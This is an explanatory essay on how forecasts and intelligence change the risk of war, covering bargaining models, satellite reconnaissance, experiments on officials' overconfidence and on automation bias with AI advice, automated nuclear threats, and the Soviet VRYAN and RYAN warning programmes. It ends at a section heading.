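
In *Learning to Fight*, Fey (2015) examined a case where A is uncertain about the strength of its rival, B, rather than about B's cost of war. A's chance of winning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%, and only B knows it. Before making a demand, A receives one imperfect piece of evidence, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report. The probability that the evidence is good news for A equals A's true chance of winning.

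Suppose that war would cost each side 10% of the prize. With no evidence, A demands 90% of the prize, and the chance of war is 80%. After bad news, which shows that B is probably strong, A reduces its demand to 70%. The chance of war still rises to 84%, because a strong B expects more than A is offering.

C is the combined cost of war to both sides, as a fraction of the prize. Without evidence, the chance of war is 1 − C. After bad news, it is 1 − 4C² if C is below one half, and zero otherwise. After good news, it is normally (√(1 + C²) − C)². The table gives the results for three cases in which the two sides have equal costs.

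| Combined cost of war | No evidence | After bad news | After good news | Average with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the prize | 80% | 84% | 67% | 76% |
| 50% of the prize | 50% | 0% | 38% | 19% |
| 95% of the prize | 5% | 0% | 18% | 9% |

Fey emphasises that when the costs of war are low or very high, A has an even chance of receiving news that makes war more likely. But the other kind of news makes war less likely, and on average evidence reduces the chance of war in the first two rows. Evidence raises the average chance of war only when combined costs exceed about 90% of the prize. As in the tough-or-soft example, an uninformed A is very cautious when costs are that high, and good news makes it bolder.

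Even with five pieces of evidence, if combined costs are below about 12% of the prize, there is at least a one-in-six chance that A will face a higher risk of war than if it had learned nothing. As the evidence accumulates without limit, the risk falls to zero. Fey found that evidence could still raise the risk of war when battles changed the balance of power as well as revealing it, and when the two sides had a second round of bargaining. He also notes that Arena and Wolford (2012) had similarly found that a state may rationally choose an amount of spying that sometimes leads to a higher risk of war than no spying.

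B may also be unsure of its own strength. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state B that receives a demand from A and can spend resources to learn its own strength secretly, for example through a military exercise. For one set of values in the paper, the chance of war is about 17% when learning takes few resources. It rises to about 33% as learning takes more, because A makes harsher demands while B still learns its strength about two-thirds of the time. Once B no longer finds learning worthwhile, neither side knows anything that the other does not, so they settle and the chance of war drops to zero.

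Gibilisco and colleagues also describe how such learning can prevent a war. When uncertainty is high and losses from war would be relatively small, A sometimes makes a harsh demand that an uninformed B would reject. If B has learned that it is weaker than it thought, it may accept.

### Rivals who choose to be unpredictable

The models so far take B's toughness as given. In Meirowitz and Sartori's *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008), two states start with no private information, and each decides how much to invest in its armed forces before they bargain. In a wide range of such models, both states have reason to keep each other uncertain about the exact amount, even though this creates a risk of war.

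A simplified version uses the numbers from the tough-or-soft example. Suppose B starts out soft but can make itself tough by secretly spending 15 on shelters and hardened bases. If A were sure B had done this, it would demand 60, and B would wish it had saved the money. If A were sure B had not, it would demand 80, and B would wish it had spent the money so that it could refuse. B therefore has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, B spends the money half the time, A demands 80 three-quarters of the time, and the chance of war is 37.5%.

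If A then acquires the 80% forecast, B arms 80% of the time and the chance of war falls to 15%. With a perfect forecast, B always arms and there is no war. The forecast makes peace more likely, but neither side is better off on average, because the cost of B's extra arms equals the losses the two sides avoid by fighting less. A government that judged the forecast only on its accuracy would miss the arms build-up that the forecast had caused.

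Secret arming can also provoke an attack before bargaining begins. Debs and Monteiro (2013) conclude in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when military investments are perfectly transparent, because the threat of a preventive war deters a state from trying to overtake its rival. If a state might be able to hide its investments, it may be tempted to complete them before the rival can respond. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

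*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a weak state that may be building a nuclear bomb. A stronger state has imperfect intelligence, and the weak state can allow or refuse inspections. In the model, less accurate intelligence makes the stronger state more aggressive, while highly accurate intelligence restrains it. The model also has a tragic outcome in which the weak state builds no bomb but refuses inspections, and the stronger state attacks even though its intelligence is correct.

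One reason for refusing might be that the weak state wants an attack. *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018) presents a later model that allows for leaders who hope that being attacked will win them support at home and abroad. A correct forecast about the bomb would not protect the stronger state from being provoked, because it mainly needs to know what its rival wants.

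A forecast's effect also depends on whether the rival knows how accurate it is. In *Attacking a nuclear facility* (Ma and Biran, 2023), better intelligence helps both states when both know its accuracy. If only the stronger state knows, the weaker one does not necessarily benefit. This is a problem for any government that hopes a secret forecasting system will reassure its rivals.

A rival that knows about the system can try to fool it. A soft B would give up as much as 20 to pass for tough, so it could stage a parade, leak an order or send a burst of military radio traffic to change the forecast. If A initially puts the chance that B is tough at 40%, the 80%-accurate forecast reduces the chance of war from 40% to 8%. But if more than about 53% of soft rivals learn to look tough, a "tough" forecast no longer justifies holding back, so A goes back to demanding 80 every time and the chance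 of war returns to 40%.

If A does not notice the deception, it will settle for 60 from many rivals who would have accepted 80, but no additional wars will result. The opposite deception is more dangerous because a strong state that looks weak will receive demands it cannot accept. Such a state may have reason to look weak if surprise would help it in battle, as Japan did before 1904.

### The temptation to strike first

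A's calculation is different when it fears an attack than when it makes a demand that B can accept or refuse. Suppose that A would lose 100 if B struck first, 60 if A struck first, and nothing if neither did. A's expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability that B will attack, so striking first looks better once that probability passes 0.6. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) presents a model of this general kind, in which a superpower chooses between striking and waiting according to how likely it thinks an enemy strike is.

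A forecast can again lead A to wait or to strike. Suppose A puts the chance of an attack by B at 65% and is about to strike. A forecast of B's intentions that is right 80% of the time will be "no attack" in 41% of such cases. A's estimate then falls to about 32%, and A waits. But suppose A starts at 30% and would have waited without a forecast. In 38% of such cases the forecast will be "attack", A's estimate will rise to 63%, and A will strike. In more than a third of those strikes, B had no intention of attacking.

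Survivable forces, such as missiles on submarines at sea, remove most of this danger. If B's forces could survive A's attack and retaliate, A might lose 95 by striking first instead of 60. That raises the trigger to 0.95, and A waits in all the cases above. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that forces able to survive an attack also put a country in a good position to deal with false alarms and accidents. A government worried about a rival's forecasting system may do better to protect its own missiles than to try to improve the rival's forecasts.

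The calculation leaves out how each side reacts to the other's precautions. Suppose A puts the chance of an attack at 40% and moves its missiles out of their bases. B sees the missiles, raises its own estimate from 30% to 50% and puts its bombers on alert. A sees the bombers, raises its estimate to 65% and strikes, although neither government initially wanted a war. A leader who relied on a computed measure of danger, as the KGB did in the 1980s, could go through the same steps with more confidence and less discussion.

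### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-fulfilling when people make it come true by believing it. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) gives an example in which two states are at peace and each can keep half of a disputed prize. Either can start a war, in which each would suffer losses equal to, say, 10% of the prize. Each state has a one-in-three chance of having a secret weakness. A state without the weakness has a 65% chance of beating one that has it. If both or neither have it, the odds are even.

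A state without the weakness therefore has a 55% chance of winning on average. After subtracting the cost of war, it expects only 45% of the prize from fighting, so it prefers peace, and peace holds if both states expect it.

But suppose each state expects a rival without the weakness to attack. Such a rival will start a war whatever the state does, so the state's own choice matters only if the rival is weak. A state without the weakness would win 65% of the time against a weak rival and expect 55% of the prize after costs, so it attacks. Both states' expectations are therefore correct, and war occurs in eight cases out of nine, even though their weapons, costs and information have not changed.

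If both governments trusted the same forecaster, a prediction of either peace or war could bring about the predicted outcome, and the forecaster's record would look excellent either way. Fey and Ramsay also warn against informing only one side. In their model, when two states are both optimistic about a war but remain at peace, fully informing one of them can leave the other as the only optimist, which leads to war.

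A self-defeating forecast has the opposite problem. Suppose B is tough with probability 0.6, but A knows nothing about B and relies entirely on a published probability of war. In that case, no figure the forecaster could publish would be right. If the figure is below 50%, A demands 80, and war follows 60% of the time. If it is 50% or above, A demands 60, and there is no war.

The forecaster can avoid this by publishing both a 60% chance of war if A demands 80 and no chance if A demands 60. Both would be correct whatever A did. But these are conditional forecasts, which have been harder for AI systems than ordinary ones, and A can test only one of them in any crisis. If A always heeds the warning, its officials will see a long series of warnings followed by peace. They may decide that the forecaster is alarmist and start demanding 80.

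### Clear and ambiguous red lines

A rival can make forecasting unnecessary by announcing its threshold for war. If A believes the announcement, it knows how to avoid a war, but it also knows it can safely escalate to just below that threshold.

Suppose that A can push B by any amount from 0 to 10 and gains one point for each unit. B fights if A pushes past B's threshold, and A thinks every threshold from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If A would lose 4 points in a war, A does best by pushing to 3 and accepting a 30% chance of war. If A would lose 10 points or more, A does best by not pushing.

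If B truthfully reveals its threshold, A stops just short of it and there is no war. When A would lose only 4 points from war, revealing the threshold removes a 30% risk of war. When A would lose 10 or more, there was already no risk, and A now pushes to 5 on average instead of leaving B alone. A state whose rival is already afraid of war may therefore prefer to keep its red lines vague. Pakistan's vagueness about when it would use nuclear weapons fits this reasoning, although India has still attacked deeper inside Pakistan over time.

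A forecast has the same effect as an announcement, except that it may be wrong and B has not agreed to it. Suppose that A's analysts put B's threshold at 6 and say that they could be off by 1 in either direction. If war would cost A 10, its best choice is to push to 5, which seems safe. But if the analysts could really be off by 2, the threshold may be anywhere from 4 to 8, and there is a 25% chance that pushing to 5 leads to war. A would have stopped at 4 if the analysts had given the correct margin of error.

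### Evidence from satellites

Reconnaissance satellites are a real case of governments suddenly learning much more about each other. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) argues in *Cold War in Space* that American and Soviet satellites provided unprecedented amounts of information and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied whether reconnaissance satellites made militarized disputes with many casualties less common, comparing pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did.

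A Lowy Institute article explains that satellites differ from most spying because they work even when the target knows about them. A spy who finds a hidden weakness has a reason to keep quiet, since the enemy would fix it if it found out, and his government may be tempted to use the secret in an attack. Because everyone knows that satellites are watching, a state planning a surprise attack has to assume that its rival will see the preparations, and a state that sees no preparations has less reason to strike first. Military advantages that are obvious to both sides also tend to lead to concessions instead of war.

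This fits the models well. Satellites reduce both the advantage of surprise and the fear of it, and both sides know roughly what the other can see. In the first-strike example, a clear photograph of bombers parked at their bases could lower A's estimate from 65% to well below the trigger.

The statistics are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because governments did not acquire satellites at random. Early and Gartzke report that their finding holds when they account for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries, but the states that could launch satellites early differed from others in many ways. Several had nuclear weapons, which may themselves have discouraged large wars. The data end in 2010, so they include only about a decade of high-quality commercial images.

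Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows that satellites do not prevent all major wars. Gartzke and Early argue only that satellites make aggression less useful, because Ukrainian soldiers know where Russia is preparing to strike.

Satellite images can also help an attacker. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, so that each could see that the other was not preparing to attack. The Soviet Union refused, arguing that the photographs could make a surprise attack easier. Both arguments may be right in the first-strike example, because photographs can reduce the estimated chance of an attack, but if they show where the missiles are, they can also reduce the losses of the side that strikes first from 95 towards 60.

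Satellites mostly show forces and preparations, and some kinds of military strength are much harder to see. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* says that satellite data can help analysts estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but that it is far harder to tell from a distance which algorithms run there. Resolve is even harder to observe. Satellites could show Arvia that Belmark was moving its missiles, but not whether Belmark's generals would go to war over the loss of a radar.

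## Experiments on confidence, probabilities and machine advice

The formal models assume that governments use forecasts sensibly. Real officials may trust them too much or too little, which experiments can measure. A forecasting system could change behaviour in a crisis by making leaders more confident in their own judgement, leading them to follow the machine against other evidence, or making them believe that their rival relies on a machine. Researchers have studied versions of all three effects, but only some studies measured escalation. In one experiment on confidence, players could start a war. The main experiments on machine advice asked people to identify aircraft, so their implications for escalation have to be inferred.

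### How often confident officials are right

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on 63,130 judgements that 1,894 military and civilian officials made between 2015 and 2023. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending the kind of course that officers normally complete to become colonels. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

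When officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Some officials answered in words, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. When officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but they were so overconfident that their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and about two-thirds of the officials did worse than 0.250.

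Suppose one of these officials tells a president that there is a 90% chance a rival will tolerate a strike. If the survey's error rate applied, the chance that the rival would fight back would be 43%, not the 10% implied by the official's estimate.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 questions reversed in this way, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. If this bias extends to red lines, Arvia's staff would give a higher chance of peace when asked "Will Belmark tolerate the loss of its radar?" than when asked "Will Belmark fight over it?"

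Brief training improved officials' scores. A randomly chosen group of 689 officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph of their errors. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it, and almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. But the trained group still did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. They took the survey straight after reading the material, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

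The officials answered quickly, without research or discussion. The choice of questions matters too, because a survey full of surprising facts would make almost anyone look overconfident. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, did much better. Events they gave an 80% chance happened 75% of the time, while only 55% of the statements that officials gave the same chance were true. But the volunteers answered different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

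Studies of official reports have found less consistent errors. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were too cautious, and another of 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and later improved. He suggests that an organisation's procedures may correct its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. A president may therefore have more reason to distrust a confident aide's advice in a meeting than a written estimate reviewed by several analysts.

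### Overconfidence and attack

In 2006, the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which participants made predictions and also decided whether to attack, a decision Friedman's officials did not face. According to a New Scientist article excerpted on Daily Kos, 200 volunteers played national leaders in a computer war game and predicted how they would rank against the other players. Those who went to war predicted an average rank of about 60th, compared with about 75th for those who avoided it.

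The average of 200 ranks is 100.5, so the players were overconfident on average, and those who fought were more so. Players who expected to do best tended to do worst. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels were unrelated to how well players expected to do.

This is direct evidence that confidence and attack go together, but it does not prove that confidence causes attack, because Johnson's team measured players' confidence rather than varying it at random. Some players may enjoy both fighting and imagining victory, which would produce the same pattern. The players' predictions were also about their overall success, and a leader can expect to win a war while being unsure whether a rival will start one.

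In the cyber wargame run by Schneider and colleagues, the researchers randomly assigned an exploit to some teams, and only teams with the exploit used nuclear weapons. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about causes, but the exploit also gave those teams a good reason to be confident. To isolate the effect of confidence, researchers would have to raise it without improving a team's real chances of success.

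### Numbers and caution

Officials have long worried that a number makes a guess look scientific. A 2007 American intelligence estimate avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this worry is justified, a system that reports a 65% chance of success could embolden a leader who would have hesitated if told that success was "likely".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether people's support for a plan changes when its chances are given as percentages instead of words. At the US National War College, 208 officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents, and rated their support for each on a seven-point scale. A random half saw the chances in words and the rest saw percentages. The researchers also tested 1,458 members of the public online,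 and gave 199 officials at a second college one version of the hostage scenario.

| Group and scenario | Change in support when chances appeared as numbers | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| War College officials, all scenarios | −0.10 | No |
| War College officials, hostage rescue with middling odds | −0.92 | Yes |
| Second college, same scenario | −0.81 | Yes |
| Public, all scenarios | −0.45 | Yes |

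Seeing probabilities as percentages made people more cautious in some cases and did not make them bolder. At the second college, officials' support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1 when they saw percentages. But the main sample of officials showed no clear overall effect, so the evidence does not show that percentages reliably make professionals more cautious.

Friedman and colleagues left open why numbers had this effect. The hostage scenario suggests one explanation. In words, it was "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" that soldiers could rescue them if they were, which sounds encouraging. As numbers, the chances were 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of success. An official who saw the percentages could more easily notice that the raid had only about an even chance of succeeding. Analysts expected the captors to kill the hostages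 if it failed.

A forecast of a rival's response might work the same way. Readers told that "Belmark will probably tolerate the strike" may focus on that outcome, and giving the probability as 65% may make it easier for them to ask about the other 35%. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Its scenarios involved a decision to use force, so they were closer to escalation than a quiz would be, but the targets were armed groups, not states that could retaliate with an army or nuclear weapons.

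Using numbers had the opposite effect on people who made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, War College officials estimated the chances that statements about foreign policy were true. Those who answered in percentages gave estimates averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who chose from seven verbal categories. Their Brier scores were also 14% worse, mainly because of the weakest forecasters. Among the better half, the difference was not significant.

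A government that asks its analysts for percentages may therefore get more extreme estimates from some of them, even if its leaders read the figures more carefully. Avoiding numbers would not solve the problem, because officials in Friedman's later survey were also overconfident when they gave their estimates in words.

### Following the machine

People can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion), and either mistake can kill people. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence system and its operators contributed to two accidents in which three people died. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

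*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023) reports an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (This is Lauren Kahn, not the strategist who devised the escalation ladder.) Each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

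How often people changed their answers on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, experience with it and how much they had heard about it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

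The fall in changed answers at the top of the index is consistent with experience protecting people from relying on AI too much, but it doesn't prove this, because half of the advice was correct and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Experienced people may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may have ignored more advice, whether good or bad. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

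It is also unclear how much of the switching was due to bias. During practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially one that the researchers describe as extensively tested. An experienced radar officer or a diplomat who knows the rival's leaders would have less reason to defer.

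### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets did much better at the task than 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
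| Changed answer when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice in easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

In the paper's summary tables, the overall rates of switching are about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the ratio between the groups is similar.

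The last two rows describe the same mistakes. The most quoted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, include rounds in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The final row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and it adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI, so it is the better guide to what happens when a system fails. The cadets' advantage remains, but it is based on only 20 occasions when a cadet followed wrong advice.

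Even a low rate of following wrong advice could matter if a warning system raises many false alarms. If a system raised 95 false alarms in 1,000 crises, and people followed them as often as they followed wrong advice about aircraft, cadets would act on about 8 of them and the public on about 17. No experiment described here shows that these rates would apply to crises. An officer might be far more careful about starting a war than about labelling a picture. But an officer might also defer to the system more readily, because a rival's intentions are harder to judge than an aircraft's shape.

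Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgement. West Point teaches all its students about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. But the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. All of them attended one American academy, 72% were men, and they took the test three years after the public did, a period in which many young people started using AI chatbots. The researchers argue that the three-year gap does not undermine the comparison, but they agree that it accounts for some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

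In the combined sample, a person's background in AI made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for whether that person was a cadet. The cadets may have been harder to mislead because of their training in making decisions, the kind of people West Point admits, or the effort they put into the test. A course about AI might not give other officers the same protection.

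The cadets were more excited about AI than the public and saw more benefits in it, but they were also more worried about its dangers. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing. How much officers say they trust AI in general may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will follow a particular piece of bad advice.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This figure is hard to interpret. Only about half of the advice was correct, so it would mean people kept their first answer in more than four-fifths of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets' first answers were usually right, so many of these "rejections" were probably cases where the cadet and the AI already agreed.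 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

### What people know about a system's errors

Users who know how often a system fails should rely on it more sensibly. The aircraft experiments tested a simple version of this idea by varying how they described the adviser. Describing an AI as well tested made the 9,000 adults only about two percentage points more likely to change their answers. Among the cadets, the same description raised the rate of switching from 4.6% to 8.5%, whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

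In this experiment, advice from the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as other advice, but the cadets had no way to know this. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but a general who hears from a supplier that a forecasting system has passed extensive tests may be in the same position as the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore be least likely to question a forecasting system's assessment of a border raid when the system was right about the previous five.

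None of these aircraft experiments showed people a range instead of a single answer, or a count of the system's past mistakes. The closest evidence comes from Friedman's two-minute training, in which officials saw how often earlier officials had been wrong and became less sure of themselves. Seeing a machine's error record would probably make its users more careful too, but they might decide that the errors came from an older version or an unusual crisis.

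The track record of a system that forecasts a rival's threshold would also be short. A system that had been right in all ten comparable crises could still have a true error rate of about 26%, since a system with that error rate would get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. Showing a leader "ten out of ten" without explaining this might lead them to rely on the system more than the evidence justifies.

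Getting people to check the advice themselves seems more promising. According to a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs encourage users to question a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. But a leader cannot check a forecast of Belmark's resolve against a guide, as anyone could with the pictures in the easier aircraft rounds. The leader may have only other uncertain forecasts to compare it with.

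A more direct test would put officials in an invented crisis and give a random half of them a forecast that the rival will tolerate a strike. Researchers would record who strikes. They could also vary whether the forecast came from an AI or an analyst, and whether it included a range or a record of past errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in strikes from 20% to 30%, they would need about 290 teams in each group. The cyber wargame had 115 teams in total.

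### Facing an automated rival

A leader may also face a rival who has handed a decision to a machine. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz studied threats to use nuclear weapons through an automated system. Automation could make a suicidal threat more believable, because the leader making it would no longer have full control. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

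Across three studies, researchers found some evidence, which they call "somewhat inconsistent", that automated nuclear threats are more credible or more effective than threats that people would carry out. Of the experiments on machines described here, these are the closest to a real question about escalation because they examine how people respond to a nuclear threat.

A threat that deters more rivals can still make nuclear war more likely. If, for example, rivals defy a human-controlled threat in 10% of crises and the leader then launches 5% of the time, the chance of nuclear use is 0.5% per crisis. If automation reduces defiance to 4% of crises but the system launches half the time when defied, the chance rises to 2%, before counting false alarms. Researchers who measured only whether people backed down would count the automated threat as a success despite this higher risk.

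Automation also removes the chance to reconsider. In 1962, Kennedy reconsidered and held back after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, whereas an automated system following his advisers' plan would have attacked.

Suppose Arvia learns that Belmark's cabinet consults an AI system that predicts Arvia will back down. Arvia might escalate to prove it wrong, or it might send a clear private warning so that Belmark's analysts could correct the prediction. Experiments on automated threats cannot show which is more likely, because in those threats the machine retaliates rather than advising the people who decide. Researchers could study this by telling half the teams in a crisis game that their rival relies on such a system and comparing how often each half escalates.

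## Warning and decision-support systems that governments have used

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told the country's leaders that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved building the model, called VRYAN, which stood for "surprise nuclear missile attack" in Russian. The KGB expected it to show when the Soviet Union had become so weak that the United States might consider such an attack.

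Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, but it never saw the model's data. Censors have blacked out the names of many of its sources.

### A score for Soviet strength

VRYAN contained 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program combined these data into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100, and the Politburo received a monthly report.

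| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Enough to be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board also reports a claim, from a source whose name remains secret, that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first within a few weeks.

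The KGB's VRYAN system measured strength but did not measure American intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained a decisive advantage. They had no past nuclear surprise attacks against which to test this assumption, and the best available evidence suggested otherwise, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

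The scale could also make a country look weaker while it was growing stronger. Suppose the Soviet Union began with a score of 50 and its power grew by 8% while American power grew by 20%. Its score would fall to 45, although it would have more weapons and a larger economy. A leader who looked only at the score might conclude that an attack was becoming more likely, when both countries were simply growing at different rates.

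The score of 45 was also less precise than it looked. If the specialists had overstated Soviet strength by an eighth, the correct score would have been 40, the critical threshold. If they had understated it by a quarter, it would have been 60, which they considered safe. They could easily have made errors of that size, because they had to decide how many tanks equal a given quantity of currency reserves.

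The KGB's concern about vulnerability had a basis. The board used American computer simulations of a surprise attack to approximate VRYAN. They suggested that surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet plans required. Most Soviet submarines were in port, and no long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off. Like the CIA in 1950, the KGB may have assessed its rival's capabilities fairly well but misjudged its intentions.

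It is unclear how much VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The board found no sign that the military had linked the model to its operational plans, or that the Politburo had prepared any action based on its results. The board speculated that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, reports that in early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate of world trends, which concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. Within months the KGB began a worldwide search for signs of an American attack. The timing fits the idea that the program had some influence on the decision to begin the search. But Fischer considers the search's origins unclear, and the Soviet leadership had other reasons to worry, including an American military build-up and the war in Afghanistan.

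### Looking for signs of an attack

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the search for signs of an attack in secret speeches in March and May 1981. Accounts often call it RYAN, leaving out the letter that stands for "surprise". The computer model estimated whether the United States was strong enough to attack, while officers working on RYAN looked for evidence that it was preparing to.

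In February 1983 KGB headquarters in Moscow sent its London station a list of seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. Officers had to find out where British leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. They had to report every two weeks, even if they found nothing, though the station often missed its deadlines. Requiring negative reports was sensible, because without them headquarters could have mistaken an unusual burst of alarming reports for a change in the world.

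*Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German and Soviet documents with essays by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, includes the KGB's catalogue of 292 indicators. The indicators covered politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. East German intelligence, which helped the KGB, reported in 1986 that it could monitor 226 of them to some extent.

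Some of the indicators were reasonable. The KGB watched two aircraft from which an American president could have commanded a nuclear war, and looked for orders to deploy nuclear weapons. Others were much less useful. Officers monitored the White House parking lot and looked for mass slaughter of cattle, though a country planning to launch missiles within hours would have little reason to slaughter its cattle first. Fischer thinks such indicators reflected how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would have prepared for war. They may also have come from studies of Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

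The KGB and the East Germans don't seem to have ranked the indicators or agreed on how many would mean that an attack was coming. If each of the 226 indicators had a 2% chance of looking suspicious in an ordinary fortnight, independently of the others, four or five would do so on average, and there would be a 99% chance of at least one. Headquarters could have received a new warning in almost every report even when nothing unusual was happening.

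Reporting practices made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that Moscow required officers to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Headquarters then became worried and asked for more. In March 1984, the London station reported a local campaign for blood donors because a rise in donations was on its list of warning signs. Moscow praised the report as especially interesting.

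That same month an article in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise reached Moscow as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". Like most KGB reports, it did not name its source, so readers in Moscow could not tell that it came from a newspaper. Two officers in London had complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing for war, but the station kept sending the reports.

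An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose officers would send an alarming report in 90% of fortnights if an attack were coming and, because Moscow demanded such reports, in 85% of fortnights if it were not. One alarming report should then raise the estimated chance of attack from 1% to only about 1.06%. But a reader who believed that officers sent alarming reports in 5% of ordinary fortnights would raise the estimate to about 15% after seeing the same report.

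In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart Markus Wolf that the indicators needed revision and that the services must avoid being deceived. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a real crisis. But the KGB expanded the programme that year, setting aside 300 posts for a new division and filling 50.

### How dangerous was 1983?

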